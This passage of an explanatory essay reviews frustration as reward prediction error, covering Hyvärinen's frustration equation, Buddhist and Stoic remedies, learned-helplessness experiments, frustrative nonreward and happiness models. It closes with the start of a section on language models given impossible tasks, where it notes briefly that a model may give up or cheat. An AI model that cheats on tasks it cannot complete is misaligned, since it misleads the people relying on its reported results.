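The last step is a hypothesis, as Hyvärinen says, though there is some evidence for it in animals. *Reward Loss as Psychological Pain* (Papini, Wood and colleagues, 2006) reviews research suggesting that losing an expected reward involves mechanisms similar to those of physical pain and fear. For example, rats used to a sweet solution drink much less when it is replaced with a weaker one. This shows that animals react strongly to some reward losses, but not that every error signal hurts. Quick changes in dopamine in the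 brain carry a signal much like the reward prediction error, but Hyvärinen thinks that other chemicals, the opioids, are mainly responsible for the feeling of pleasure. If so, an error signal and the feeling that usually goes with it can each occur without the other.

Several other processes can increase the suffering from a single failure. A neural network learns only a little from each example, so the brain benefits from replaying past events and imagining future ones. But people often react to these simulations as if they were real. Hyvärinen describes watching a tiger attack someone in a television drama and feeling afraid again each time he remembered the scene that evening. Emotions such as fear also interrupt whatever the agent is doing, which can spoil its plans. People also judge their own long-term success, so a series of small failures can lead to the larger disappointment of not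 being good enough.

### Insatiability

An agent built to maximise reward has no reason to stop at any particular amount. In *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, Hyvärinen imagines a cleaning robot that gets a reward for every speck of dust and works for a while in an unusually dusty building. At first it gets more reward than it expected. It then learns to expect the higher amount, so when it returns to an ordinary building, it gets less than it expects and is disappointed.

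Suppose an ordinary room is worth 5 and a dusty one 10, and after each room the robot moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards what it found. In the dusty building, its prediction errors are 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on, which add up to 50. Back in ordinary rooms, its reward losses follow the same sequence, so under this simple rule the pleasant surprises and the later disappointments are equally large in total.

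A robot that expects 10 units of dust in every room and finds 10 has no reward loss, even if it could use much more. Learning what to expect explains why an improvement brings no lasting pleasure, but it doesn't produce permanent frustration unless wanting more is itself a form of frustration.

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes that an agent should choose its own goals by the prediction errors it expects from pursuing them. An agent that chose goals only by expected reward would keep returning to the nearest easy one. If it chooses by expected prediction error, a goal it has mastered loses its appeal, because reaching it is no longer a surprise, and the agent moves on to something it doesn't yet know how to do. On this view, the restlessness that Hyvärinen blames for suffering also keeps an agent learning.

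### The frustration equation

Hyvärinen combines reward loss with the processes that strengthen or weaken its effect:

$$\text{frustration} = \text{perceived reward loss} \times \text{certainty} \times \text{attention} \times (1 + \text{number of replays}).$$

Certainty is how sure the agent is that it perceived the loss correctly, from 0 to 1. Attention includes how seriously the agent takes the loss. Suppose someone expected five pieces of chocolate and got none, is 80% sure of this, gives it half their attention and replays it twice. The frustration is 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 3 = 6, where the 3 counts the original event and the two replays. Without the replays it would be 2, and with no attention it would be zero. Hyvärinen multiplies the factors so that there is no frustration if any one of them is zero.

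Hyvärinen doesn't expect the equation to measure anyone's suffering. It is more useful as a list of things a person could try to change. To test it as a law, researchers would have to check whether halving someone's attention to a loss halves their distress. They would also need a way to separate the factors, since a person who replays a loss is also paying attention to it. The equation also leaves out how firm the expectation was. Someone promised five pieces of chocolate and someone with an even chance of ten or none both expect five, so if they get nothing, they have the same reward loss, but the one who was promised the chocolate would probably be more upset.

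### Why a calibrated agent still has reward losses

The equation makes it possible to say more exactly when frustration is inevitable. Let $R$ be the reward and $\mu$ its true average given what the agent knows. A calibrated agent expects $\mu$, so its prediction error, $R-\mu$, averages zero. This means that the shortfalls and the pleasant surprises must be equally large on average. Together they make up the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the reward and $\mu$, so the shortfalls account for half of it:

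$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\mu-R)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|R-\mu|.$$

The average reward loss is positive whenever the reward varies. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of paying 10 and otherwise pays nothing, so the agent expects 5. Its reward loss is 5 when it gets nothing and 0 when it gets 10, which averages to 2.5.

As with the delivery robot, knowing the odds doesn't remove the loss. A chess program that correctly gives itself a 30% chance of winning still has an average reward loss of 0.21 per game, even though the rules of chess involve no randomness.

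But the agent can avoid reward loss by avoiding rewards that vary. The farmer from the weather example pays 10 to protect the crop for a night and loses 100 if frost hits it unprotected. Counting from the moment the farmer hears each night's forecast, the averages over 100 nights are:

| Policy | Total cost | Total reward loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect, expecting frost on 10% of nights | 1,000 | 900 |
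| Always protect | 1,000 | 0 |
| Protect when the chance of frost is above 10% | 600 | 380 |
| Know the weather in advance | 100 | 0 |

The farmer who protects every night is never disappointed, because the cost is always 10. The farmer who uses the forecasts pays 400 less but is badly disappointed about four times in the 100 nights. Without perfect foresight, minimising frustration and maximising reward lead to different choices. Frustration is therefore inevitable only for a calibrated agent that pursues uncertain rewards, and a capable agent will usually have good reason to pursue them.

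As with the robot's deliveries, the reward loss depends on the period over which it is calculated. Over 100 of the even gambles, it averages 250 if the agent compares each result with what it expected, but only about 20 if it compares just the final total with the expected 500. Hyvärinen applies his equation separately to each time scale, from milliseconds to years, and thinks that losses over very short periods probably hurt much less.

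Scarce data can add to these losses when an agent has to choose. Suppose there are two such gambles, and the agent's rough estimate of each is equally likely to be 3 or 7. If it picks the gamble with the higher estimate, that estimate will be 7 three times out of four. The agent therefore expects 6 on average but gets 5, and its average reward loss rises to 3. A calibrated agent would expect only 5, because it would know that it has probably overestimated the option that looks best.

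### Happiness as prediction error

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) uses almost the same quantity, the full reward prediction error, to define an agent's happiness at each step. It sets aside whether the agent feels anything. In one example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane just before hearing that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her prospects are now much worse, so overall she is unhappy. If she had boarded expecting a crash, the news would have changed little and she would have been happy about the drink.

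They trace happiness to two sources, luck and pessimism. An agent that knows the world perfectly can't be pessimistic about it, and its good and bad luck cancel on average. They therefore prove that the agent's expected happiness is zero, whatever policy it follows.

In the even gamble, this agent's happiness is 5 or −5, averaging 0. Hyvärinen's measure gives an average reward loss of 2.5 for the same outcomes because it counts only the disappointments. Whether life is painful for a well-informed agent then depends on whether pleasant surprises make up for unpleasant ones. Hyvärinen links pleasant surprises to pleasure, but his equation sets them to zero. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce suffering, but an agent with a positive average reward loss isn't necessarily having a bad time overall. If bad surprises feel worse than equally large good ones feel good, the average in this gamble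 would be negative even with the good ones counted. Daswani and Leike found that their definition matched players' reported happiness in a gambling game about as well as the players' total winnings did, which doesn't settle the question.

They also show that an agent can be unhappy on average because it knows too much about what it is missing. Suppose the delivery robot has learned that the bridge route delivers 90% of parcels on time and judges each day by that standard, but keeps taking the market route, which delivers only 60% on time. Its average happiness is −0.3 per trip, the negative of its regret.

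### Remedies from Stoic and Buddhist philosophy

Hyvärinen's chapter *Reprogramming the brain to reduce suffering* looks for ways to reduce the factors in the equation. The obvious way to reduce reward loss is to get more reward, but other people want the same things, and expectations rise with success. He therefore turns to methods that Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommended long ago:

- **Recognise how little you control.** The Stoic philosopher Epictetus taught that possessions, other people and their opinions are outside our control, and that we shouldn't regard them as good or bad. Early Buddhist philosophers went further and denied that even one's own thoughts and feelings are fully one's own. Someone who accepts this gives a lower probability to getting what they want.
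- **Expect less.** Before going to the public baths, Epictetus advised, picture people splashing, pushing, swearing and stealing. Buddhists similarly remind themselves that possessions break and pleasures fade.
- **Doubt the loss.** People can't be sure how good or bad an outcome really was. A drink that tasted good may be unhealthy, and a setback may turn out well. Later Buddhist philosophers applied similar doubts to all perceptions and categories, under the name of "emptiness".
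- **Want less.** An agent with no desire for something can't be frustrated by not getting it. Hyvärinen thinks that many human desires are "evolutionary obsessions", such as the craving for sugar, which people would switch off if they could.

Hyvärinen thinks agreeing with these ideas is not enough, because the parts of the brain that produce expectations learn mostly from experience rather than argument. He sees meditation as a way to provide that experience. A person who watches thoughts and feelings come and go sees directly how unpredictable and uncontrollable they are. Meditation may also reduce replays by quietening the mind, and help people notice a desire before they act on it.

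### What lower expectations cost

In the even gamble, an agent that lowers its expectation from 5 to 2 has a reward loss of 2 when it gets nothing and none when it wins. Its average reward loss falls from 2.5 to 1. But if it is offered a choice between the gamble and a sure 3, it takes the 3, although the gamble is worth 5 on average. Over 100 such choices it gives up 200 in reward on average. Each time it expects 3 and gets 3, so its reward loss is zero and doesn't signal the mistake.

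The agent could avoid this mistake by lowering all its expectations in the same proportion. If it also values the sure 3 at 1.2, it still prefers the gamble. But it would also have to discount the downsides of acting, such as effort. If the gamble takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2.5, taking part is worthwhile, but an agent that values the gamble at 2 and doesn't discount the effort will do nothing.

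Daswani and Leike consider the extreme case of an agent whose forecasts are fixed below the worst possible outcome. It is happy at every step, but because it makes the same forecast for every situation, it has no basis for choosing between actions and does nothing sensible. Milder pessimism can also lead to bad choices. In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is and get no reward, or take a reward of -1 to reach a place where it gets 2 at every later step. A slightly pessimistic agent never leaves, and its happiness stays at zero, while a slightly optimistic one has one unhappy step followed by many happy ones as its forecasts catch up with the rewards.

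Correcting an expectation that is too high has none of these disadvantages. An agent that expects 8 from the gamble has an average reward loss of 4, and it would wrongly turn down a sure 6. Lowering its expectation to 5 reduces its disappointment and improves its choices. Hyvärinen's advice is strongest where people overestimate their control, which he argues they often do.

Correcting a forecast may hurt at the time, even when the correction is justified. Hyvärinen's first edition includes the example of neighbours who may start a noisy renovation. Suppose the noise would be worth −10 to someone who gives it a 20% chance. They expect −2, so the noise brings a reward loss of 8. If they raise their estimate to 90% beforehand, they expect −9 and the noise brings a loss of only 1. But under the full definition of reward prediction error, lowering the forecast from −2 to −9 already produces an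 error of −7, so the total loss is 8 in both cases.

Gershman shows more generally that when expected prediction errors are summed, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving only the difference between the true value and the agent's original estimate, provided the agent doesn't change how it estimates along the way. An agent that starts out too hopeful can therefore expect the same total disappointment whether it comes early or late. Preparing for the worst would still help if calm reflection hurts less than a sudden shock, which seems plausible, but the prediction errors alone don't imply it. Gershman also notes that an overly hopeful agent has a reason to avoid information, since it can expect bad news. For instance, people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

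### Doubting losses and wanting less

Doubting a loss makes sense when the agent didn't see what happened. In Hyvärinen's example, an agent that swallows its chocolate without looking shouldn't send a strong signal about how much it got, because that signal would be mostly guesswork and a poor guide to future behaviour.

The doubt has to apply to gains as well. Suppose an agent learns the value of the even gamble by adjusting its forecast slightly after each result, but gives losses only half their proper weight. Its forecast then settles at about 6.7 instead of 5, where the weakened losses balance the gains. Its average loss signal falls by only a third, from 2.5 to about 1.7, and it now prefers the gamble to a sure 6. If it gives half weight to both gains and losses, its forecast stays at 5 and its average loss signal halves, but it learns half as fast and gets less pleasure from winning.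 Hyvärinen recommends doubting perceptions in general, so equal doubt is closer to his proposal.

Wanting less removes frustration most completely, and whether an agent loses anything by it depends on which rewards matter. An agent that stops wanting the gamble gives up an average reward of 5 each time. If the reward is something like sugar, which a person would prefer not to crave, giving it up may be no loss. But an agent can't use its existing rewards to decide which of them to discard, because by that standard giving up any reward looks like a mistake. Hyvärinen relies instead on people's considered judgement of what is good for them. People can also benefit from giving up goals they still value but can't reach.

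### How far to go

Critics of Buddhism have long pointed out that expecting little and wanting little sounds like depression. In *Recapitulating and unifying interventions*, Hyvärinen replies that hardly anyone reduces their expectations and desires that much. Most people in industrialised societies have too many desires and can benefit from having fewer. Even experienced meditators rarely eliminate desire, and Buddhist teaching recommends a "middle way". Monks and nuns may go further, but their way of life suits people with few desires.

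He also argues that a depressed person differs from someone who calmly expects nothing. The depressed person still judges their life by how much reward they think they should be getting, and feels bad about falling short. If they really believed no reward was possible, that standard should also drop to zero, and they would have nothing to feel bad about.

The advice to be moderate is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the tradeoff. In the gamble, the agent made the wrong choice while it still expected 2, well before it expected nothing. Hyvärinen accepts that the methods have drawbacks and says people must weigh them according to their own values.

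Another objection is that agents need frustration to learn. Hyvärinen replies that learning to satisfy a pointless or insatiable desire has little benefit, and that learning might not require the error signal to be conscious. He concludes that people could remove most of their frustration without learning any worse. The calibrated agent gives him some support, because once it knows the odds of an unchanging gamble, its remaining losses teach it nothing. But it can only tell that the odds haven't changed by continuing to check its errors, so it can't safely switch off the error signal.

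In the *Epilogue*, Hyvärinen suggests that an agent that expects no reward could still act from habit. It might have learned to perform a certain action in a certain situation, and could keep doing so without predicting a reward. He interprets the Stoic and Taoist ideal of acting naturally in this way. Other traditions offer other motives, such as duty in some Hindu philosophy and helping others in later Buddhism.

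An agent can act without expectations, since a program can store a rule for acting without storing what the action is worth. The delivery robot could take the bridge every morning with no expectation of success. But someone must first learn the rule, usually from rewards, and a habit adapts poorly to change. If the bridge closed, the robot would need some measure of success to tell that another route was now better. Habits without expectations would therefore work best for familiar tasks in a stable world, where a planning agent would be least frustrated anyway.

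### What the theory leaves out

Hyvärinen says little about why error signals should feel like anything. He accepts that computing an error may not be enough for suffering, and that a thermostat registers the wrong temperature without being in pain. He says that an AI system "suffers" only in the sense that it produces such signals, and he invites sceptical readers to treat the theory as a thought experiment about what the system would feel if it were conscious. So we can't tell from the theory alone whether a language model that keeps failing at a task feels frustrated.

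The gap between error signals and conscious suffering limits the claim that intelligence must bring suffering. Hyvärinen imagines a drug that leaves error signals intact but keeps them out of consciousness. If such a drug is possible, an agent could learn from its mistakes without suffering from them. He thinks some meditators come close to this by observing a loss as just another event in the mind. He also allows that an agent might not need error signals if its designers made it intelligent enough from the start, though he considers intelligence without learning very difficult to achieve.

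Hyvärinen tries to explain fear, disgust, stress and low self-esteem all as forms of frustration, and he leaves it to future research to decide whether that works. Some Buddhist interpretations hold that desire is painful in itself, even before anything goes wrong, and he isn't sure how to fit this into his theory. He acknowledges that the theory almost completely neglects social life, and that it may not cover some social emotions or the feeling that life has no meaning.

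A lonely person who correctly expects to spend tomorrow alone has no reward loss when that happens, but is still lonely. Hyvärinen could say that the person's desire for company is frustrated, since he also counts unfulfilled desires as frustration. But a calibrated forecast doesn't limit that kind of frustration, and lowering the forecast further wouldn't relieve it.

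## Animals and people facing outcomes they cannot control

If frustration is an error signal, it should lead an agent to change what it does. But sometimes nothing the agent does makes any difference, and all it can learn is that trying is pointless. Psychologists began studying this situation in the 1960s by giving dogs electric shocks they couldn't stop. Many of these dogs later failed to escape shocks they could easily have stopped, a failure known as *learned helplessness*.

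### Dogs that stopped trying

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, wanted to separate the effect of the shocks from the effect of having no control over them. They used three groups of eight dogs:

- Dogs in the "escape" group hung in a harness and received 64 shocks, about 90 seconds apart. A dog could end each shock by pressing a panel beside its head.
- Dogs in the "yoked" group received 64 shocks in the same harness, but pressing the panel did nothing. Each shock lasted as long as the corresponding shock had lasted on average in the escape group, for a total of 226 seconds.
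- Dogs in the third group received no shocks at this stage.

The next day, each dog had ten trials in a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a shock. The dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping the barrier. If it did not jump, the trial stopped 60 seconds after the lights dimmed.

| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
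|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 s | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 25.9 s | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 s | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

When Seligman and Maier retested the six worst dogs a week later, five failed every trial. The groups were small, and the researchers had dropped two dogs from the escape group because they never learned to press the panel. Dropping them could have left the escape group unusually capable, although one of the two later escaped normally in the box.

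The escape and yoked groups had received the same amount of shock, so Seligman and Maier concluded that the difference was due to control. A dog has control over an outcome if some action changes its probability:

$$P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{action}) \neq P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{no action}).$$

For the yoked dogs, a shock was equally likely to end whether or not they took any given action. Seligman and Maier proposed that the dogs learned this and expected the same in the box, so they had less reason to try. The earlier learning could also make it harder for them to learn from a success. Some of the helpless dogs jumped the barrier and ended a shock, but then went back to enduring later shocks.

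Two simpler explanations didn't fit the results. The yoked dogs hadn't just got used to shocks, since the escape group had received as many without becoming helpless. They also hadn't learned a movement in the harness that interfered with jumping, since dogs paralysed by a drug during the inescapable shocks became helpless too.

In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to jump the barrier before they received inescapable shocks in the harness. They still escaped well afterwards, and they pressed the useless panels more than dogs with no earlier experience, as if they expected to find a way out. Nine other dogs first received shocks in the box, where jumping didn't end the shock, and this experience didn't protect them from helplessness. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, reduced helplessness in already helpless dogs by repeatedly forcing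 them to make the movement that ended the shock.

Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found a similar effect in people. Some participants heard an unpleasant noise they couldn't stop, and others worked on problems that had no solution. Both experiences made people worse at escaping noise and at solving anagrams, so the effect carried over between different kinds of tasks.

### Passivity as the default

Overmier and Seligman had found earlier in 1967 that helplessness disappeared if 48 hours passed between the harness and the box. This was hard to explain from the start, because a dog that has learned it has no control ought to remember this for a while. Seligman and Maier suggested that a temporary emotional state was also involved, and that the first session in the box had prolonged it in the five dogs that were still helpless a week later.

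The three-group design also can't distinguish between two opposite explanations. Shocks may do no lasting harm unless the animal learns that it has no control, or prolonged shocks may make any animal passive unless it learns that it has control. Either way, only the yoked group should end up helpless.

In *Learned helplessness at fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) wrote that their original theory "got it backward". They now argued that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, and that animals instead learn that they have control.

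In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) review the rat experiments that changed their minds. One rat could end shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, while a second rat received the same shocks but had a wheel that did nothing. Only the inescapable shocks strongly activated serotonin-releasing neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem. Blocking this activity prevented rats from later becoming passive, and activating the neurons with a drug made rats passive without any shocks.

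These results identify a cause of passivity in the brain, but they don't show whether the brain is responding to the absence of control or to its presence. Several further findings point to its presence:

- The inputs that excite the dorsal raphe nucleus were equally active with and without control. For example, *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit Is Critical* (2016) found that control didn't reduce the excitatory input from a region called the lateral habenula.
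- The medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, can inhibit the dorsal raphe nucleus. Escapable shocks activated the neurons that connect the two, and inescapable shocks did not.
- When researchers silenced the medial prefrontal cortex during escapable shocks, the rats learned to turn the wheel as well as ever. Later, though, they were as passive as rats that had had no control.
- When researchers activated the same region during inescapable shocks, the rats later escaped normally, although they had never had any control.

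Perhaps the most telling result is that silencing the medial prefrontal cortex made no difference to the yoked rats. If this region detects whether an action has any effect, and if passivity depends on learning that it has none, then silencing the region should have protected them from becoming passive. The rats could still have learned through some other region that they had no control, but the simplest reading is that passivity doesn't require this learning.

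The new account also explains why helplessness fades. Inescapable shocks leave the serotonin neurons oversensitive for a few days, about as long as the passivity lasts. The protection gained from controlling shocks lasts much longer. Rats that had this control at 35 days old were still protected against inescapable shocks 56 days later, because the experience had changed the pathway from the prefrontal cortex so that even shocks they couldn't control activated it.

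Most of this work used male rats. Female rats learned to turn the wheel just as well, but having control did not protect them. Baratta and colleagues traced this to the females relying more on a brain system for habits, which doesn't track whether an action causes its outcome. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex shifted them to one that does, and control then protected them too. Even in males, control doesn't prevent every effect of shock, as their stress hormones rose by the same amount with or without it.

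The revised theory explains the effects of shocks better than those of insoluble problems. An insoluble problem is annoying, but it is hardly a prolonged threat that should trigger a default passive response in the brainstem. Hiroto and Seligman's participants may well have drawn a conclusion about the tasks instead.

### Helplessness as a prior

In *A Bayesian Formulation of Behavioral Control* (2009), Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan treat helplessness as a prior belief about how much an agent's actions determine what it gets. An agent that has just found one environment uncontrollable will reasonably expect less control in the next one, and it may then stop trying without any error in its reasoning.

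Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*, use a simpler version, in which an action gives more control if it produces the same outcome each time. Imagine a row of slot machines. After $N$ pulls of one machine, $N(r)$ of which gave reward $r$, the agent predicts

$$P(r) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+N}\,B(r) + \frac{N(r)}{\alpha+N},$$

where $B(r)$ spreads the probability evenly over all possible rewards. The number $\alpha$ expresses the agent's prior about control. If $\alpha$ is near zero, the agent expects a machine to keep doing what it has done so far. If $\alpha$ is very large, past results tell it almost nothing.

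In their example, the rewards run from 1 to 5. The agent has pulled one machine five times, getting 2 twice and 4 three times, and a second machine is untried. With two pulls left, the expected totals are:

| Prior about control | Start with the known machine | Start with the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ($\alpha$ near 0) | 6.40 | 6.72 |
| Weak ($\alpha = 5$) | 6.21 | 6.16 |
| None ($\alpha$ infinite) | 6.00 | 6.00 |

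An agent that believes in control tries the new machine, because if it pays 5 once, it will probably pay 5 again. An agent with a weaker belief in control thinks a good result is less likely to recur, so it has less reason to look for one. It also learns little from a single result, since with $\alpha = 5$ the first pull gets only a sixth of the weight. That may be why a helpless dog could jump the barrier, end a shock and then not jump again.

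Huys and colleagues acknowledge that consistent outcomes aren't necessarily controllable. If every action reliably led to the same shock, the outcome would be perfectly consistent, but the animal would still be helpless. The 2009 model therefore also accounts for how much of the available reward the agent can obtain.

They tested the simpler model on 17 healthy people and 15 people with major depression. Each participant visited 100 imaginary casino rooms and made eight choices in each. The machines were erratic in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the rest, like the move from the harness to the box. The model gave the participants' actual choices an average probability of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for a simple learning rule and 0.37 for chance. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire behaved as if they expected less control, and this link was much stronger in the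 rooms with mostly reliable machines.

The model's two main parameters, belief in control and sensitivity to reward, were enough to classify 83% of the participants correctly as depressed or healthy. This result is promising, but the sample was small and the two groups were not paid equally. Healthy participants could win up to $50, while the patients, for ethical reasons, played for no money, which could have made them care less about the rewards.

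Thinking may also be less worthwhile for an agent that believes it has little control. Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013), in *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, found that the more control an agent believes it has, the more mental effort it should put into planning. Their simulated helpless agent was less likely to repeat a choice that had been rewarded or to avoid one that had led to a loss, a pattern researchers had already observed in depressed patients.

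Such priors seem fairly stable across tasks. In *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025) gave 279 people two tasks in which they could accept a guaranteed bad outcome or make a costly attempt to avoid it. The same kind of prior, about whether acting would help, explained their choices in both tasks, whether they stood to gain or lose.

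### When giving up is the right decision

The neuroscientist Romain Ligneul thinks people who do badly after uncontrollable stress are more likely to be responding rationally than to have had their thinking impaired by the stress (quoted in Neuroscience News, *How Does the Brain Know Whether Our Actions Actually Make a Difference?*). Whether they are right to give up depends on how similar the new situation is to the old one and on what they would lose by testing whether they can control it.

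Suppose a dog enters the box believing there is a 90% chance that it works like the harness, where nothing helped. If it doesn't, the dog thinks jumping has a 50% chance of working, which makes the overall chance 5%. Suppose also that if jumping works once, it always works. On a single scale of unpleasantness, the effort of a jump counts as 1 and a full shock counts as 10.

With one shock left, jumping is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10% chance of working, so the dog should stay put. With 50 shocks left, a successful jump would save 10 immediately and 9 on each of the other 49 shocks, or 451 in total, so jumping is worth trying if it has more than about a 0.22% chance of working. Giving up can therefore be a mistake even when the dog correctly believes that the box is probably inescapable.

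Giving up makes sense when the agent has very strong evidence that the new situation has the same cause, when each attempt uses a lot of resources or is dangerous, or when there is little left to gain. Otherwise, a passive agent risks no longer collecting the evidence that would correct its beliefs. The cautious Bayesian agent that stopped pulling a lever and missed the later rewards made the same kind of mistake, for equally sensible reasons.

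Some researchers doubt that beliefs about control are what matter. *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* (2014) separated three possible reasons people stop exploring: they lack control, exploring pays little on average, or it rarely pays. How often exploring paid best predicted whether people kept going. An option that always pays 1 has the same average as one that pays 100 once in every 100 tries, but someone who judges the second option by its last five results will see no reward 95% of the time, and so would give up without needing any belief about control.

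*Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026) also distinguishes between influencing an outcome and getting the result one wants. For this reason, its experiment varied people's control and the frequency of rewards separately. A rower in a strong current can steer the boat but may still be unable to reach a landing upstream. The rower's problem is uncontrollable by the definition used for the delivery robot, even though rowing affects where the boat goes.

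### When an expected reward doesn't come

Animals also react strongly when a reward they have learned to expect fails to appear. Psychologists call this *frustrative nonreward*. Unlike learned helplessness, it takes only one missing reward to set off, and animals often become more active at first instead of less.

Rats sometimes respond to a smaller reward just by lowering their forecast until it matches. When researchers reduced the sugar at the end of a runway, the rats gradually slowed to the speed appropriate for the weaker solution, which looks like ordinary learning from prediction errors. But once the same rats reached the sugar, they stopped licking after a few seconds and moved around, and they licked less than rats that had only ever had the weak solution. The smaller reward alone can't explain such a large drop in licking, so the drop must depend on the comparison with the old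 reward.

There is good evidence that this comparison is unpleasant. A large drop in sugar raises rats' stress hormones, and they will learn to escape from the place where the drop happened. They also drink more alcohol afterwards if it is available, unless they were previously trained with rewards that came only some of the time. Benzodiazepines, which reduce anxiety, weaken the reaction, though usually from the second disappointing session onwards. Monkeys that expected banana and found lettuce, a food they would normally eat, rejected it and became aggressive towards the experimenter.

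Papini and colleagues suggest that the reaction serves to break an animal's attachment to a source that has run out, so that the animal looks elsewhere. They call this the *incentive disengagement hypothesis*. Disengaging should matter most for mammals, which have large brains and burn energy quickly, so they can't wait long at an empty source.

Suppose a feeding place drops from 10 units of food a day to 2, while other places average 6. An animal that moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each day's result needs seven days before the forecast falls below 6. If frustration drives it away after the first poor day, it gains an average of 24 units over the next six days, not counting the time and energy spent travelling. But if that day was bad luck and the old place still averages 10, the animal loses an average of 4 units for every day it stays away. This kind of frustration is therefore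 useful where food sources tend to dry up for good, but harmful where they only fluctuate.

Frustrated animals often try harder before they leave, which the hypothesis doesn't easily explain. People do this too. *The dynamics of frustration* (Fung, Mobbs and Camerer, 2018) cites an experiment in which people earned money by pressing a lever. After the first press that went unrewarded, they pressed an unrelated "reset" lever with more force. A burst of effort might be a last check that the source is empty, or it might provide energy for the search, but the present evidence doesn't settle which. Researchers know much more about how frustrative nonreward works than about whether it helped animals survive.

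Fung and colleagues proposed to measure frustration with the same formula as Hyvärinen's reward loss. They planned to have 40 people squeeze a grip sensor for money while the computer secretly made some trials impossible. If the formula is right, people should squeeze hardest after an isolated failure that follows a run of wins, and less and less hard during a long run of failures. An earlier finding suggests the formula is incomplete. People report more frustration when they are blocked close to a reward or after working hard for it, but the expected reward doesn't include effort already spent.

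### Happiness from one gamble to the next

Robb Rutledge and colleagues tested a related formula on happiness in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014). Participants repeatedly chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices, they rated how happy they felt at that moment. The model predicts this rating as

$$H_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j\le t}\gamma^{\,t-j}C_j + w_2\sum_{j\le t}\gamma^{\,t-j}E_j + w_3\sum_{j\le t}\gamma^{\,t-j}P_j .$$

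Here $C_j$ is the amount from a guaranteed option chosen on trial $j$, $E_j$ is the average value of a chosen gamble, and $P_j$ is the prediction error when the gamble pays out. The weights $w$ vary from person to person. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less. If it is 0.6, an event five trials before the latest one has about 8% of its influence.

In a laboratory group of 26 people, the model explained on average about 47% of the variation in each person's happiness ratings. The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a short version of the task on their phones. Recent expectations and prediction errors explained happiness better than the amount a player had earned so far.

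By Daswani and Leike's definition, a player who knows the odds has an average happiness of zero. In Rutledge and colleagues' model, expectations also raise happiness directly, so looking forward to a good gamble makes people happier before they know the result. Following the advice to lower one's expectations therefore makes the outcome a more pleasant surprise but takes away some of the pleasure of anticipation.

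Later studies support the general approach but differ on the details. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) gave 75 people a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Players saw the sizes on each trial but had to learn the probabilities. Their happiness followed surprises about whether they would win, and the size of the win didn't matter. If this is right, people's moods respond to errors they can learn from, which fits Hyvärinen's error signal better than the original model does.

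*The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (Keren et al., 2021) challenged the assumption that recent events affect mood most. In its gambling tasks, a model that gave more weight to early events predicted mood better. *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks* (Jangraw et al., 2023) found a larger problem for all such models. Across 28,482 people, mood got worse as the session went on. It fell by about 14% after seven minutes of rest, when there were no rewards to compare with expectations, so some of what looks like disappointment in a long experiment may be boredom.

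### Letting go of unattainable goals

These experiments last minutes or days. Over longer periods, people can abandon a goal altogether. Psychologists call withdrawing effort and commitment from an unattainable goal *disengagement*, and taking up a new goal *re-engagement*. They usually measure both with questionnaires about how easily a person does each.

Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath combined 31 samples in a 2020 meta-analysis, *Goal adjustment capacities and quality of life*. The figures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

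| | Disengagement | Re-engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of life | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Positive signs of well-being | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Negative signs, such as depressive symptoms | −0.12 | −0.17 |

These effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who is better than average at letting go has about a 53% chance of an above-average quality of life, and someone who is better than average at finding new goals has about a 56% chance.

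The data also can't show that letting go of goals makes people feel better. People who are already happy, healthy or well off may find it easier to let go because they have more alternatives. The same person usually reports both how easily they let go and how they feel, so a cheerful outlook could raise both scores. The questionnaires rely on people's own judgement that a goal was unattainable. Someone who drops goals too early may count them as impossible and never find out otherwise, just as a dog that never jumps never learns that it can escape the box.

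Still, the two columns differ as one would expect if abandoning a goal is useful mainly because it allows a person to take up another. Abandoning a goal is linked to somewhat less distress but hardly at all to positive feelings, while finding a new goal is linked to both less distress and more positive feelings. In the feeding example, too, leaving the old place helped only because another place was better. If every other place had offered 1 unit a day, the animal would have done better to stay and get 2.

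## Language models given tasks they cannot complete

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. With tools for running code or opening files, it can work as an agent. If its task turns out to be impossible, it can report this, which the dogs in the shock experiments could not do. It can also give up, keep trying or cheat.

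Researchers have tested models with contradictory code, broken tools and users who reject every answer. Their results concern three kinds of frustration that are easy to confuse. *Expressed* frustration is what a model writes, such as "I give up". *Internal* frustration is a pattern of activity in the network that accompanies failure and affects behaviour. *Felt* frustration would be an experience of frustration, which models may or may not have.

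### Tests that contradict the task

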